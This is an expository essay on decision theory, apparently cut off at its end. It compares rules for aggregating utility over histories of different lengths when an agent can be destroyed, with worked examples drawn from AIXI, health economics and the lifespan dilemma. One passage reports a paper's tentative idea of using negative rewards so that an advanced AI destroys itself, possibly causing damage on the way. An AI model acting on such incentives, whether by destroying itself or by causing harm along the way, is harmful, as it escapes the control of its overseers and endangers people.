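# Aggregating utility across branches for agents that can be destroyed

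## Decision trees and the end of an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on them, usually a person in the literature but sometimes a machine. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the option with the highest total. This is hard to apply when the agent might cease to exist partway through. One possible future might last a day and another decades, and the agent needs a way to compare them before it has any numbers to weight. Several candidate rules exist, and they can lead to different choices about the same risk.

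### Trees, policies and histories

A decision tree shows everything that could happen from the first choice onwards. The version in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is typical. At a choice node, the agent picks which branch to follow. At a chance node, a random event determines the branch, and each branch has a fixed probability. A history is one complete path through the tree. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) represents a history as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, of any finite length. A history can end because the problem is over or because the agent is destroyed, after which it observes and chooses nothing.

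A policy specifies what the agent does at every choice node it could reach, or "under all contingencies" (*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, section 9.3, *Sequential Decisions*). Given the tree and the policy, the probability of each history is the product of the probabilities along its path.

A decision tree can contain plans that the agent would not carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and then go home, but knows that he will stay once he hears them. That plan is a path through his tree, but he would be naive to count it among his options, so he chooses to be tied to the mast. Most of the writers cited in the entry on this point want an agent to plan backwards in this way, from what it expects to do later to what it should do now.

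### Expected utility and where its numbers come from

The expected utility of a policy is a sum over histories:

EU(policy) = Σ p(h) · U(h)

Here p(h) is the probability of history h under that policy and U(h) is the utility of h. *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, from the same textbook, applies the formula to a delivery robot that may slip and fall down some stairs. The robot can go the short way, with a 0.2 chance of an accident, or the long way, with a 0.01 chance. It can also wear pads, which are heavy but make a fall less severe. On the short way with pads, a fall has utility 35 and a safe arrival 95, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The expected utility is 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without them, and 74.55 for the long way with them. The robot should therefore wear the pads and take the short way. The 35 is the utility of the whole trip, including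 the fall, so the calculation doesn't require working out how much of it comes from the first minute.

The best-known argument for weighing options by expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. It states that an agent's preferences meet four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The first condition is that the agent can compare any two lotteries. The second is that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. The third, continuity, is that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the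 same proportion, does not change how they rank.

Continuity implies that no outcome, including the agent's own destruction, can be so bad that the agent refuses every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people say they would not risk their life for ten dollars at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a small risk of death for ten dollars. If the reply is right, being killed enters the expected-utility sum as an outcome with finite utility.

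The weighted sum relies on a condition called independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, you prefer an apple to a banana and are offered two coins with the same chance of heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and the same chocolate on tails. Independence requires you to prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, justify this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed tails, you get chocolate whichever coin you chose, and if it landed heads, you would rather have chosen the apple coin. The argument assumes that you never get both prizes, so the chocolate cannot make the apple better or worse.

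Not everyone accepts the independence condition. In a case due to the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and here many people switch to the lottery with the $2,500 prize. Independence forbids the switch, because in each choice tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options. Some philosophers keep the condition by describing the outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing. Others, including Lara Buchak, weaken the condition and let an agent give extra weight to the risk of a bad result. This dispute is about how to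 combine possible futures, and it would remain even if every future had the same length.

The theorem fixes utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, both of which are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The relative distances between outcomes still matter. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows that the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice. If the chance of rain is 0.6 and the utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry without one, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes are in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now better. Changing only the unit and zero point replaces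 every U(h) with a·U(h) + b, where a is positive. Because the probabilities sum to one, every policy's expected utility becomes a·EU + b, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Two operations that look alike

Most models of long-lived agents also assign a stage utility to each time step of a history. The agent combines the stage utilities within each history to get that history's value, then combines the values of the histories to get the policy's value. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from a numerical reward signal, the phrase "the expected value of the cumulative sum" of rewards covers both operations, which makes it easy to assume that they share one justification.

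The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem settles how to combine histories by multiplying each history's utility by its probability and adding the results. When its outcomes are complete histories, which can be of any finite length, the theorem only gives each history a utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that with only the theorem's four conditions, "all orderings of the trajectories are possible", where a trajectory is a history. In their example, two routes lead to the same midpoint and two more lead on from it. An agent may prefer one onward route if it arrived by the first route and the other if it arrived by the second, without breaking any of the four conditions.

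This can easily happen with money. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, describes an agent whose utility for a total of x dollars is the logarithm of 1 + x, and who must choose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If offered this choice once, the agent takes the $400. After winning $1,000 in a first round, however, it prefers the gamble, because another $400 would add 0.336 to its utility, while the gamble would add 0.693 half the time, or about 0.347 on average. Its one-shot utilities therefore cannot be added over two rounds, even though it maximises expected utility throughout. Megiddo also argues from the law of large numbers that the gamble must win over enough rounds. That argument is weaker than the two-round example, because an agent whose aversion to risk is the same at every level of wealth can keep refusing the gamble forever.

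A plain sum of stages therefore needs an extra assumption. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if an agent can ignore its past when it compares futures, the utility of a history is the reward of its first step plus a multiplier times the utility of everything after, and the multiplier can differ from step to step. To remove the multiplier, they add a stronger condition, additivity, which implies that the agent can optimise each unknown part of a history separately and forget the parts already fixed. Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with a condition that also covers discounting. Without discounting, if one extra step must go in front of one of two equally likely histories, the agent must not care which. An agent that would rather not delay the better history violates this condition. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise adds an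 axiom to separate current consumption from what follows, on top of ordering and continuity over entire life paths.

Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always make rewards add up by defining the reward of a step as the change in utility from appending it to the history so far. But each reward then depends on the entire past, so the sum is only the utility of the whole history. The substantive assumption is separability, meaning that a stage's value does not depend on the other stages.

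### What destruction changes

If an agent has a fixed lifespan, so that every history has the same number of stages n, expected total utility and expected average utility per stage rank policies in the same order. Each history's total is n times its average, so each policy's expected total is n times its expected average.

When an agent can be destroyed, its possible lives differ in length, and total and average utility can rank them differently. The essay *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven stages with utility 1 each and a life of a single stage with utility 10. The longer life has the higher total (11 against 10) but the lower average (1 against 10). The comparison involves no probabilities, so expected utility theory cannot decide between the two methods. The same question arises in population ethics, where the number of people varies instead of the number of stages.

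The starting point of the utility scale is also no longer a matter of convention. Subtracting 2 from every stage utility in the essay's example changes the totals to −11 and 8, so summing now favours the short life. Adding b to every stage utility adds b·n to the total of a history with n stages, and this amount is the same for all histories only if they have the same number of stages. Averages all shift by b, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent that sums must therefore specify a zero point, the stage utility that is exactly as good as not existing for that stage. The additive theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh sets this point by giving the empty trajectory utility 0, which leaves only the unit of measurement free.

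The same problem arises in formal models of artificial agents. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find that assigning a utility to each history requires deciding how to treat hypotheses that predict only the beginning of a history. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that in one standard formalism the agent behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although no one explicitly assigned it that value.

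### Two roads

A small example is enough to tell the rules apart. An agent chooses once between a safe road, where each stage has utility 2, and a risky road, where each stage has utility 3. The risky road has a chance node after its first stage, where the agent is destroyed with probability 1/2. The problem ends at stage ten, and reaching stage ten counts as survival.

| Road | Probability | Number of stages | Utility of each stage | Agent survives |
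|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Risky, unlucky | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| Risky, lucky | 1/2 | 10 | 3 | yes |

The stage utilities are measured from the zero point, so every stage on either road is better than not existing for that stage. In the formulas below, n(h) is the number of stages in history h, and S(h) is the sum of its stage utilities. "All h" means every history possible under the policy, and "surviving h" means only those in which the agent reaches stage ten.

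| Rule | Value of a policy |
|---|---|
| Expected-total rule | Σ p(h) · S(h), over all h |
| Expected-average rule | Σ p(h) · S(h) / n(h), over all h |
| Pooled-average rule | [Σ p(h) · S(h)] / [Σ p(h) · n(h)], over all h |
| Survivor-conditional rule | [Σ p(h) · S(h)] / [Σ p(h)], over surviving h |
| Unweighted branch sum | Σ S(h), over surviving h |
| Whole-history utility | Σ p(h) · U(h), over all h, with U(h) given directly |

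The expected-total rule, the expected-average rule and whole-history utility all use the expected-utility formula and differ only in their choice of U(h). The pooled-average and survivor-conditional rules divide by a quantity that depends on the policy, and the unweighted branch sum drops the probabilities. In general, no choice of U(h) turns any of these last three rules into an expected utility, so an agent that follows one of them violates at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

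## Summing over a lifetime, with destruction worth zero

The expected-total rule is the usual way of valuing a policy in reinforcement learning, and health economists use it too. The agent multiplies each history's total by that history's probability and adds the results. In the running example, the safe road is worth 20. The risky road gives an even chance of a total of 3 or 30, so it is worth 16.5, and the agent takes the safe road.

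You can get the same numbers one stage at a time, by multiplying each stage's utility by the probability that the agent reaches it and adding the results. On the risky road the first stage contributes 3 and each of the other nine contributes half of 3, which again makes 16.5. If every stage has the same utility, the total is that utility times the expected number of stages, here 3 × 5.5. The calculation has no term for destruction, because a stage the agent never reaches adds nothing to the sum, just like a stage with utility 0. Destruction therefore lowers the total by exactly what the remaining stages would have been worth.

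The risky road raises utility by 1 in each of 5.5 expected stages, for a gain of 5.5. It also eliminates 4.5 expected stages that would be worth 2 each on the safe road, for a loss of 9.

### Moving the zero point

Suppose we subtract 2.5 from every stage utility. The safe road now has ten stages of −0.5, for a value of −5. The risky road has stages of 0.5 and a value of 2.75. The agent switches to the risky road, although a stage there is still 1 better than a stage on the safe road.

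In general, subtracting c from every stage lowers a policy's value by c times its expected number of stages, E[n]:

Σ p(h) · [S(h) − c·n(h)] = Σ p(h) · S(h) − c · E[n]

The safe road's value becomes 20 − 10c and the risky road's becomes 16.5 − 5.5c. The two are equal when 3.5 = 4.5c, so the agent switches at c = 7/9.

| Subtracted from each stage | Value of the safe road | Value of the risky road |
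|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 7/9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2.5 | −5 | 2.75 |

When c = 1, every stage on both roads is still better than not existing, yet the agent accepts an even chance of destruction. The stages it could lose are now worth only 1 each, so the expected loss is 4.5, while the gain from better stages is still 5.5.

This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which allows adding a constant to the utilities only if it is the same for every history. Subtracting 2.5 per stage takes 25 from a ten-stage history and 2.5 from a one-stage history, so the new utilities describe an agent with different preferences. Multiplying every stage utility by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, because it multiplies every history's total by that number.

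You could keep the agent's preferences fixed by adding nine stages of 0 to the unlucky history and subtracting c from those as well. With c = 2.5, both roads then lose 25, so the safe road stays ahead, at −5 against −8.5. But each stage lost to destruction now counts as −2.5 instead of 0. The agent's choices depend on the difference in utility between having a stage and not having it, and an agent that sums needs some way to determine that difference.

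The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a medical measure for comparing treatments by the length and quality of the life that follows. *Your Money or Your Life* (Smith and Keeney, 2005) describes it as the sum of a patient's health scores over the periods of their life. Perfect health scores 1. A state of health scores 0 if the patient would be indifferent between spending the rest of their life in it and dying immediately. A patient who picks the treatment with the most expected QALYs follows the expected-total rule, with a zero point set by their own preferences rather than by the analyst's choice of scale.

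### Destruction as a state with zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies agents whose zero point is set by default, without anyone having to choose it. The best known is AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its surroundings by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent assigns a probability to each possible next percept. These probabilities can sum to less than one, because some programs run forever without producing another percept and no general method can identify them all in advance. The shortfall is called the semimeasure loss. If the only possible percepts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2.

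The paper interprets this loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step, although Wyeth and Hutter consider reading it as ignorance instead. The argument for death is that a policy needs the latest percept to select the next action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can do nothing more.

A more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. There the agent receives the same percept and reward forever, and the modeller has to choose the reward. The paper's equivalence theorem connects the two models. Any environment with semimeasure loss can be extended with a death percept that has reward 0, occurs with the missing probability, and repeats with certainty once it has occurred. The probabilities then sum to one, and the theorem states that every policy has the same value as before.

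The proof is that histories without the death percept keep their old probabilities and rewards, and the death percept only adds terms multiplied by 0. On the risky road, for example, the loss after the first stage is 1/2, and the unlucky history totals 3 whether it stops there or continues with nine stages of 0. The agents in the paper also discount later rewards and divide the sum by the total of the discount weights. This divisor is the same however long the agent lives, so their rule is still a total, not an average over the agent's actual lifespan.

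Two further theorems assume that the agent knows the true environment and that at least one available action has a value other than 0. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0, because no rewards follow it. If rewards are never negative, some other action must be worth more than 0, so the agent will not choose certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let the agent live is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

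Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to turn the first kind of agent into the second. In a model whose probabilities sum to one, the same shift would make no difference, because death would have an explicit reward that shifted with the others. In the semimeasure version, death has no explicit reward to shift, so its implicit reward stays at 0.

The theorem about non-negative rewards covers only actions that are certain to kill the agent. An agent with rewards of 1 per stage on the safe road and 2 on the risky road never receives a negative reward, but it still takes the risky road, with its even chance of destruction. When some rewards are positive and others negative, neither theorem applies, and the agent has to work out in each situation whether its expected future total is above or below 0.

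The paper tentatively suggests that negative rewards could serve as a safety device for artificial agents, because a system that became capable of destroying itself would do so before it could make itself dangerously intelligent. The paper concedes some of the obvious problems with this. An agent that wants to be destroyed may do a lot of damage on the way, and someone would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. The theorems also describe idealised agents that no computer could run. AIXI does not know its true environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death from experience in which it has always survived.

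### A constant for being alive

The economists Hall and Jones (2007) ran into the same problem when they asked, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, what share of its resources a country should spend on health. In their simplest model, the risk of death is the same at every age, and a person with a life expectancy of x years consumes an amount c each year. Utility after death is set at zero, so expected lifetime utility is x · u(c), which has the same form as the 3 × 5.5 of the risky road.

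The difficulty comes from the utility function economists often use, u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ controls how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls off. Hall and Jones think γ is probably greater than 1. If γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = −1/c, which rises with consumption and flattens out, as it should, but is always negative, so every year alive counts as a loss. If c is 4, each year has a utility of −0.25, so a life of 40 years totals −10 and a life of 80 years totals −20. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2021), in *Value of Life and Annuity Demand*, note that people in many economic models are better off dead for this reason and would deliberately raise their own mortality if they could.

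Most models of saving over a lifetime take the probability of surviving to each age as given and are used only to work out how much a person should save. Adding a constant b to the utility of each year alive then adds b times life expectancy to the total. Life expectancy is the same for every savings plan, so the plans stay in the same order and the absurd placement of the zero point goes unnoticed. The zero point matters only when the person can change how long they live.

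Following the economist Sherwin Rosen, Hall and Jones and many others fix this by adding the constant. With u(c) = b − 1/c, a year has positive utility if the person consumes more than 1/b, so choosing b sets the level of consumption at which being alive is no better than being dead. Smith and Keeney use a differently shaped curve with a parameter for this level. In their main example, it is $10,000 a year for a 30-year-old professor named Jack. Some economists instead leave the utility of being alive unchanged and subtract something for being dead. Rosen showed that this is equivalent, as you would expect if only the difference between the two matters.

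Economists can estimate b from how people trade money against the risk of death. The dollar value of a year of life is the utility of that year divided by the utility of one more dollar. With u(c) = b − 1/c, this is b·c² − c. If a person consumes $40,000 a year and values an extra year at $100,000, a rough figure that Hall and Jones take from earlier work on health spending, then b is 0.0000875 and the zero point is about $11,400 a year. If the person values an extra year at $200,000, the zero point falls to about $6,700.

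The evidence does not narrow down the zero point much. If people will pay $2,000 to lower their risk of death by one in a thousand, economists put the value of a statistical life at $2 million. Hall and Jones report estimates from about $2 million to $9 million. Such figures are good evidence that most people consider their lives well above the zero point, but much weaker evidence about where that point is, because finding it requires extending an assumed utility curve down to levels of consumption far below those of the person in the calculation.

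Getting the sign right also does not always make people cautious. Hall and Jones mention Rosen's observation that death can still be attractive at low levels of consumption if it leaves more to consume while alive. With u(c) = b − 1/c, anyone who consumes less than twice the zero-point level gains by accepting a life expectancy 1 per cent shorter in return for consuming 1 per cent more each year. They are in the same position as the agent with c = 1, who values every stage but still takes the risky road.

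Pashchenko and Porapakkarm describe two situations in which the constant b has a more complicated role. In the first, people's dislike of risk is separate from their dislike of fluctuation over time, which standard expected utility does not allow. The constant can then affect savings even if nobody can change their survival chances. As it rises, people who dislike risk more than fluctuation buy fewer annuities, which pay an income only while the buyer is alive. In the second, people care about what they leave to their heirs. The utility of death then depends on the size of the bequest, so b alone no longer determines when life is better than death.

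The expected-total rule can justify very large spending on survival. As people get richer, each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, but each extra year at a given level of consumption is worth as much as the last. If the person with a zero point of $11,400 doubles their consumption to $80,000, the value of an extra year rises from $100,000 to $480,000. Hall and Jones project that the optimal share of US spending devoted to health will probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of the century. Their conclusion that the share should rise with income does not depend on simple addition. It would also hold if lifetime utility were u(c) multiplied by a power of life expectancy, even one that gave extra years sharply diminishing value.

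*The Value of Health and Longevity* finds that improvements in health are worth more when people are already healthier. We would expect this when adding up value over future years, because preventing one cause of death is worth more if nothing else is likely to kill the person soon afterwards.

### A long life that is barely tolerable

If additional stages never lose value, enough of them can outweigh any short life. Ten stages worth 3 each total 30, as do 3,000 stages worth 0.01 each. One more stage makes the long life better, even though each of its stages is barely better than nothing. Making the stages worse only increases the number needed, as long as each is still worth more than zero.

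*Aggregating utility across time* objects that a person can surely prefer the short, happy life without being irrational. A utilitarian who adds up well-being at each moment would also have to say that choosing the short life is morally wrong, even if the choice affects nobody else, and the essay finds this equally hard to believe.

One possible reply is that when people hear of a life barely worth living, they picture a worse life than that. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this reply to a similar problem about populations. Someone may decide not to end their life even though it contains more sorrow than happiness, and Yudkowsky thinks we should not create lives like that. If the lives do contain more good than bad, he thinks a large enough number of them is better than a few excellent lives, and that we resist this only because we are bad at imagining large numbers.

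The first part of the reply is less useful for a single agent. No one is deciding whether to create the agent, and the zero point is already the level at which it would be indifferent between continuing and dying. A stage worth 0.01 is therefore one the agent would rather have than not, even after counting any sorrow in it. That leaves the claim about large numbers, which may explain why people fail to see the difference between a thousand years and a million. But 3,000 stages is not hard to grasp, and many people would still choose the ten good ones.

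Discounting later stages prevents the result in this example. If each stage counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, any number of stages worth 0.01 add up to at most 1, while the ten stages worth 3 add up to about 28.7. But a stage 500 steps ahead then counts for less than 1 per cent of the present one, so the agent would accept a loss of 400 at that stage in exchange for a gain of 3 now. A person can dislike the idea of a long, dull life without being this indifferent to their own future.

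### The lifespan dilemma

The long, dull life involves no risk, but if the agent can trade away some of its chance of survival for a longer life, the expected-total rule can lead it to almost certain death. Yudkowsky's essay presents this as the lifespan dilemma, and *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, traces it to an argument by Wei Dai.

You begin with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within an hour. Someone offers to multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999 and to replace your lifespan with ten to the power of its current number of years. The deal looks excellent, so you accept it, and then you get the same offer again. After about 2.3 billion trades, you have one chance in 10^1000 of living for an unimaginably long time, and otherwise you die within the hour. If you would now pay a penny to return to the original 80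 per cent, you end up with the gamble you started with and a penny less.

Even if utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, each trade still brings an enormous gain, because the logarithm of the new lifespan is as large as the old lifespan.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version with simpler numbers. An agent has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 10 × 0.999 = 9.99, so an agent that values every happy year equally and follows the expected-total rule accepts them all. After 50,000 trades, its chance of living for 10^50,000 years is less than one in 10^21, and it almost certainly dies that night.

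This cannot happen on the two roads, because no history on them has more than ten stages and no total exceeds 30. The dilemma needs totals without an upper limit, but given those, it depends little on the details of the rule. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes allows the agent to turn down any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. It may be reckless, meaning that for any sure payoff and any tiny probability, some finite prize is worth the gamble. Or it may violate transitivity, so that A is better than B and B better than C, but A is not better than C. If the ranking is not timid, the devil can always find another acceptable trade, and transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first.

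The most direct way to refuse is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose Y years of happy life have utility Y/(Y + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent accepts the devil's first five trades, which leave it with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth, and would do so even if the new ticket gave a trillion times as many years. More years could raise its utility by at most 0.1 per cent, which is slightly too little to make up for the lost probability.

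This agent still maximises expected utility, but it no longer adds up the utilities of separate stages. The value of a year depends on how many other years there are, which violates separability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that giving up separability has strange consequences. If good lives add value only up to some limit, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might hardly matter, just because things once went very well in distant galaxies. Similarly, another good year would hardly matter to an agent that had already lived long enough.

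A limit on utility can also make an agent extremely cautious. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin decides between a very long happy life and an hour of misery. An agent close enough to the limit would refuse to extend the happy life from 10^10 years to 10^80 years if this added one second to the misery. If someone offers the same kind of trades with years of suffering, the agent also needs a lower limit on utility. A lower limit implies that further years of a bad life eventually become less bad as they accumulate, which Beckstead and Thomas doubt. This implication seems to be the hardest part of the proposal to accept.

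Discounting by time works for the same reason as a limit, because it caps the value of a lifetime. If stage utilities have a maximum and each stage counts for 1 per cent less than the last, no lifetime can be worth more than 100 times that maximum. The agent still adds up its stages, with weights, but it has to care very little about the distant future. If stage utilities can grow faster than the discount shrinks them, the value of a lifetime has no limit and the dilemma returns.

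Another option is to discount small probabilities by ignoring any outcome that is too unlikely. An agent that does this no longer maximises expected utility, and it must decide what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas point out that "ten years of happy life" can happen in countless slightly different ways, each unlikely enough to ignore. They suggest a better version that sets aside only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties. But then it matters enormously to the agent which side of the threshold a probability falls on. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it.

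A threshold also does little to keep the agent alive. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the agent would accept 11,507 of the devil's trades before refusing one. By then it would have just over a one in 100,000 chance of surviving the night. A higher threshold would stop it sooner, but would also make it ignore ordinary risks that people have good reason to care about.

The remaining option, which Beckstead and Thomas give some support, is to accept all the trades. People have trouble understanding very large numbers, and in real life they would be sensible to suspect that the devil was lying. If you set those doubts aside, the reckless choice may be the right one.

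But recklessness also causes trouble with gambles that have infinitely many possible results. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is better than any prize it could give. Whatever you won, you would want to give it up for another go, and you would know this before you started. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a similar problem, whether or not it uses expected utility, unless it denies that one option is at least as good as another whenever its result is at least as good in every case.

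The possibility of living forever creates a worse problem for the expected-total rule. A reckless agent prefers any chance, however small, of some sufficiently long good life to a hundred good years for certain, so it must also prefer the same chance of an endless good life. No gamble between an endless good life and immediate destruction is exactly as good as the hundred years, because any chance of the endless life makes the gamble better. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so the agent's preferences no longer have the expected-utility form that the rule was supposed to provide.

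## Whether missing probability means death

AIXI's value of zero for death depends on interpreting the semimeasure loss, the probability missing from its predictions, as a chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the loss could instead reflect the agent's ignorance of what happens next. The two interpretations can lead to different choices, because an agent that is only ignorant of the future has no reason to value the missing stages at zero.

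### Programs that stop predicting

AIXI's probabilities come from a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It defines a string's probability as the chance that a computer given random bits as its program prints output beginning with that string. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it, so short programs count for more than long ones. As data comes in, the predictor drops every program whose output doesn't match the data and predicts with the rest. AIXI uses an interactive version, in which the programs take the agent's actions as input and print percepts.

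The missing probability is the share of programs, by weight, that fit the data so far but print nothing more. Suppose this share is 20 per cent, while 50 per cent print a 1 next and 30 per cent print a 0.

No algorithm can find and remove all of these silent programs. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by repeatedly revising an estimate, which eventually settles near the right number, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if the silent programs are removed first, even this kind of approximation is impossible for some choices of the underlying computer.

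### Two readings of the gap

On the death reading, every program is a hypothesis about the whole world, and a program that stops describes a world in which the agent's history ends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also interprets semimeasures literally, taking the value of a string to be the probability that a random sequence begins with it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, if the sequence may be finite, these values determine exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The semimeasure loss at a given point is the probability that the history ends there.

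On the ignorance reading, a program is only a tool for prediction, and one that stops has no more predictions to make. The history continues, but the missing 20 per cent gives no information about how. The agent therefore has a set of probability distributions, which Wyeth and Hutter call the core, containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example, the probability of a 1 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability of a 0 is the remainder.

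An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility U that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. Suppose a 1 has utility 10 and a 0 has utility 4. The utility is at least 4 whichever symbol comes next, which contributes 4, and it rises by another 6 with probability 0.5, which contributes 3. The integral is therefore 7.

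The worst distribution in the core gives the same answer. It moves all the missing probability to the 0, which is worth 4, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. For semimeasures like AIXI's and bounded utilities, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility in the core, so an agent that maximises it is planning for the worst distribution there. If the missing probability is read as death and an ended history is worth 0, the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2.

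### What an interrupted history is worth

Wyeth and Hutter came to this problem by trying to give AIXI goals other than reward. They replace the sum of discounted rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that what happens very late can change the utility only very slightly. Without it, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/t by acting at step t, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

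If utility is a sum of rewards, we can value an interrupted history by the rewards received so far. A general utility function has no such partial sum, so we have to choose a value for an interrupted history. The death reading allows any value, while the Choquet integral assigns the utility of the history's worst possible continuation.

The two readings give every policy the same value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, and death is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward, so neither adds anything to the rewards already earned. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem therefore recovers AIXI's usual value function without assuming that missing probability means death.

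The Choquet rule is also compatible with expected utility, because the same calculation is an ordinary expectation over finite and infinite histories in which each finite history has the utility of its worst continuation. However, some preferences make sense only if missing probability means death. An agent might want its history to end once it has finished a task, and value that ending above the worst continuation. No Choquet integral of this kind can represent that preference.

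### The perilous environment

The readings give different results in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. At every step the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the history. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t, starting from t = 1, so the weights sum to 1.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1 at every step, for a value of 1. If it always chooses action 2, the probability that it receives the reward at step t is also 2^−t, because it must survive t risks to get that far. On the death reading, the value is

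2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the agent prefers action 1. This assumes that a fatal step pays nothing. Action 2 then pays 1 on average at the current step, the same as action 1, and puts the future at risk for no gain. If the fatal step paid its 2 before the history ended, always choosing action 2 would be worth 4/3, and the agent would prefer it.

Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward here. They do not give the figure, but it can be calculated. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every missing step. The agent therefore gets 1 at each step, plus an extra 1 with probability 2^−t. The steady 1 contributes 1 in total, and the extra contributes 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Always choosing action 2 therefore has a value of 4/3, and the agent prefers it to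 action 1.

A third option is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, which is similar to applying the survivor-conditional rule step by step. The only percept that can follow action 2 has a reward of 2, so rescaling makes that reward certain. By the same kind of calculation, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 with rescaling.

The rule recommends the dangerous action, despite being built on the worst case, because the worst case here is no worse than playing safe. If the list of possible rewards also included 0, even if neither action ever gave that reward, the missing steps would be worth 0 and the value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3. If the lowest possible reward were −1, the value would fall to 0. The agent's caution therefore depends on the worst reward it considers possible, which may be unrelated to how bad destruction would be.

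### Adding a constant to every reward

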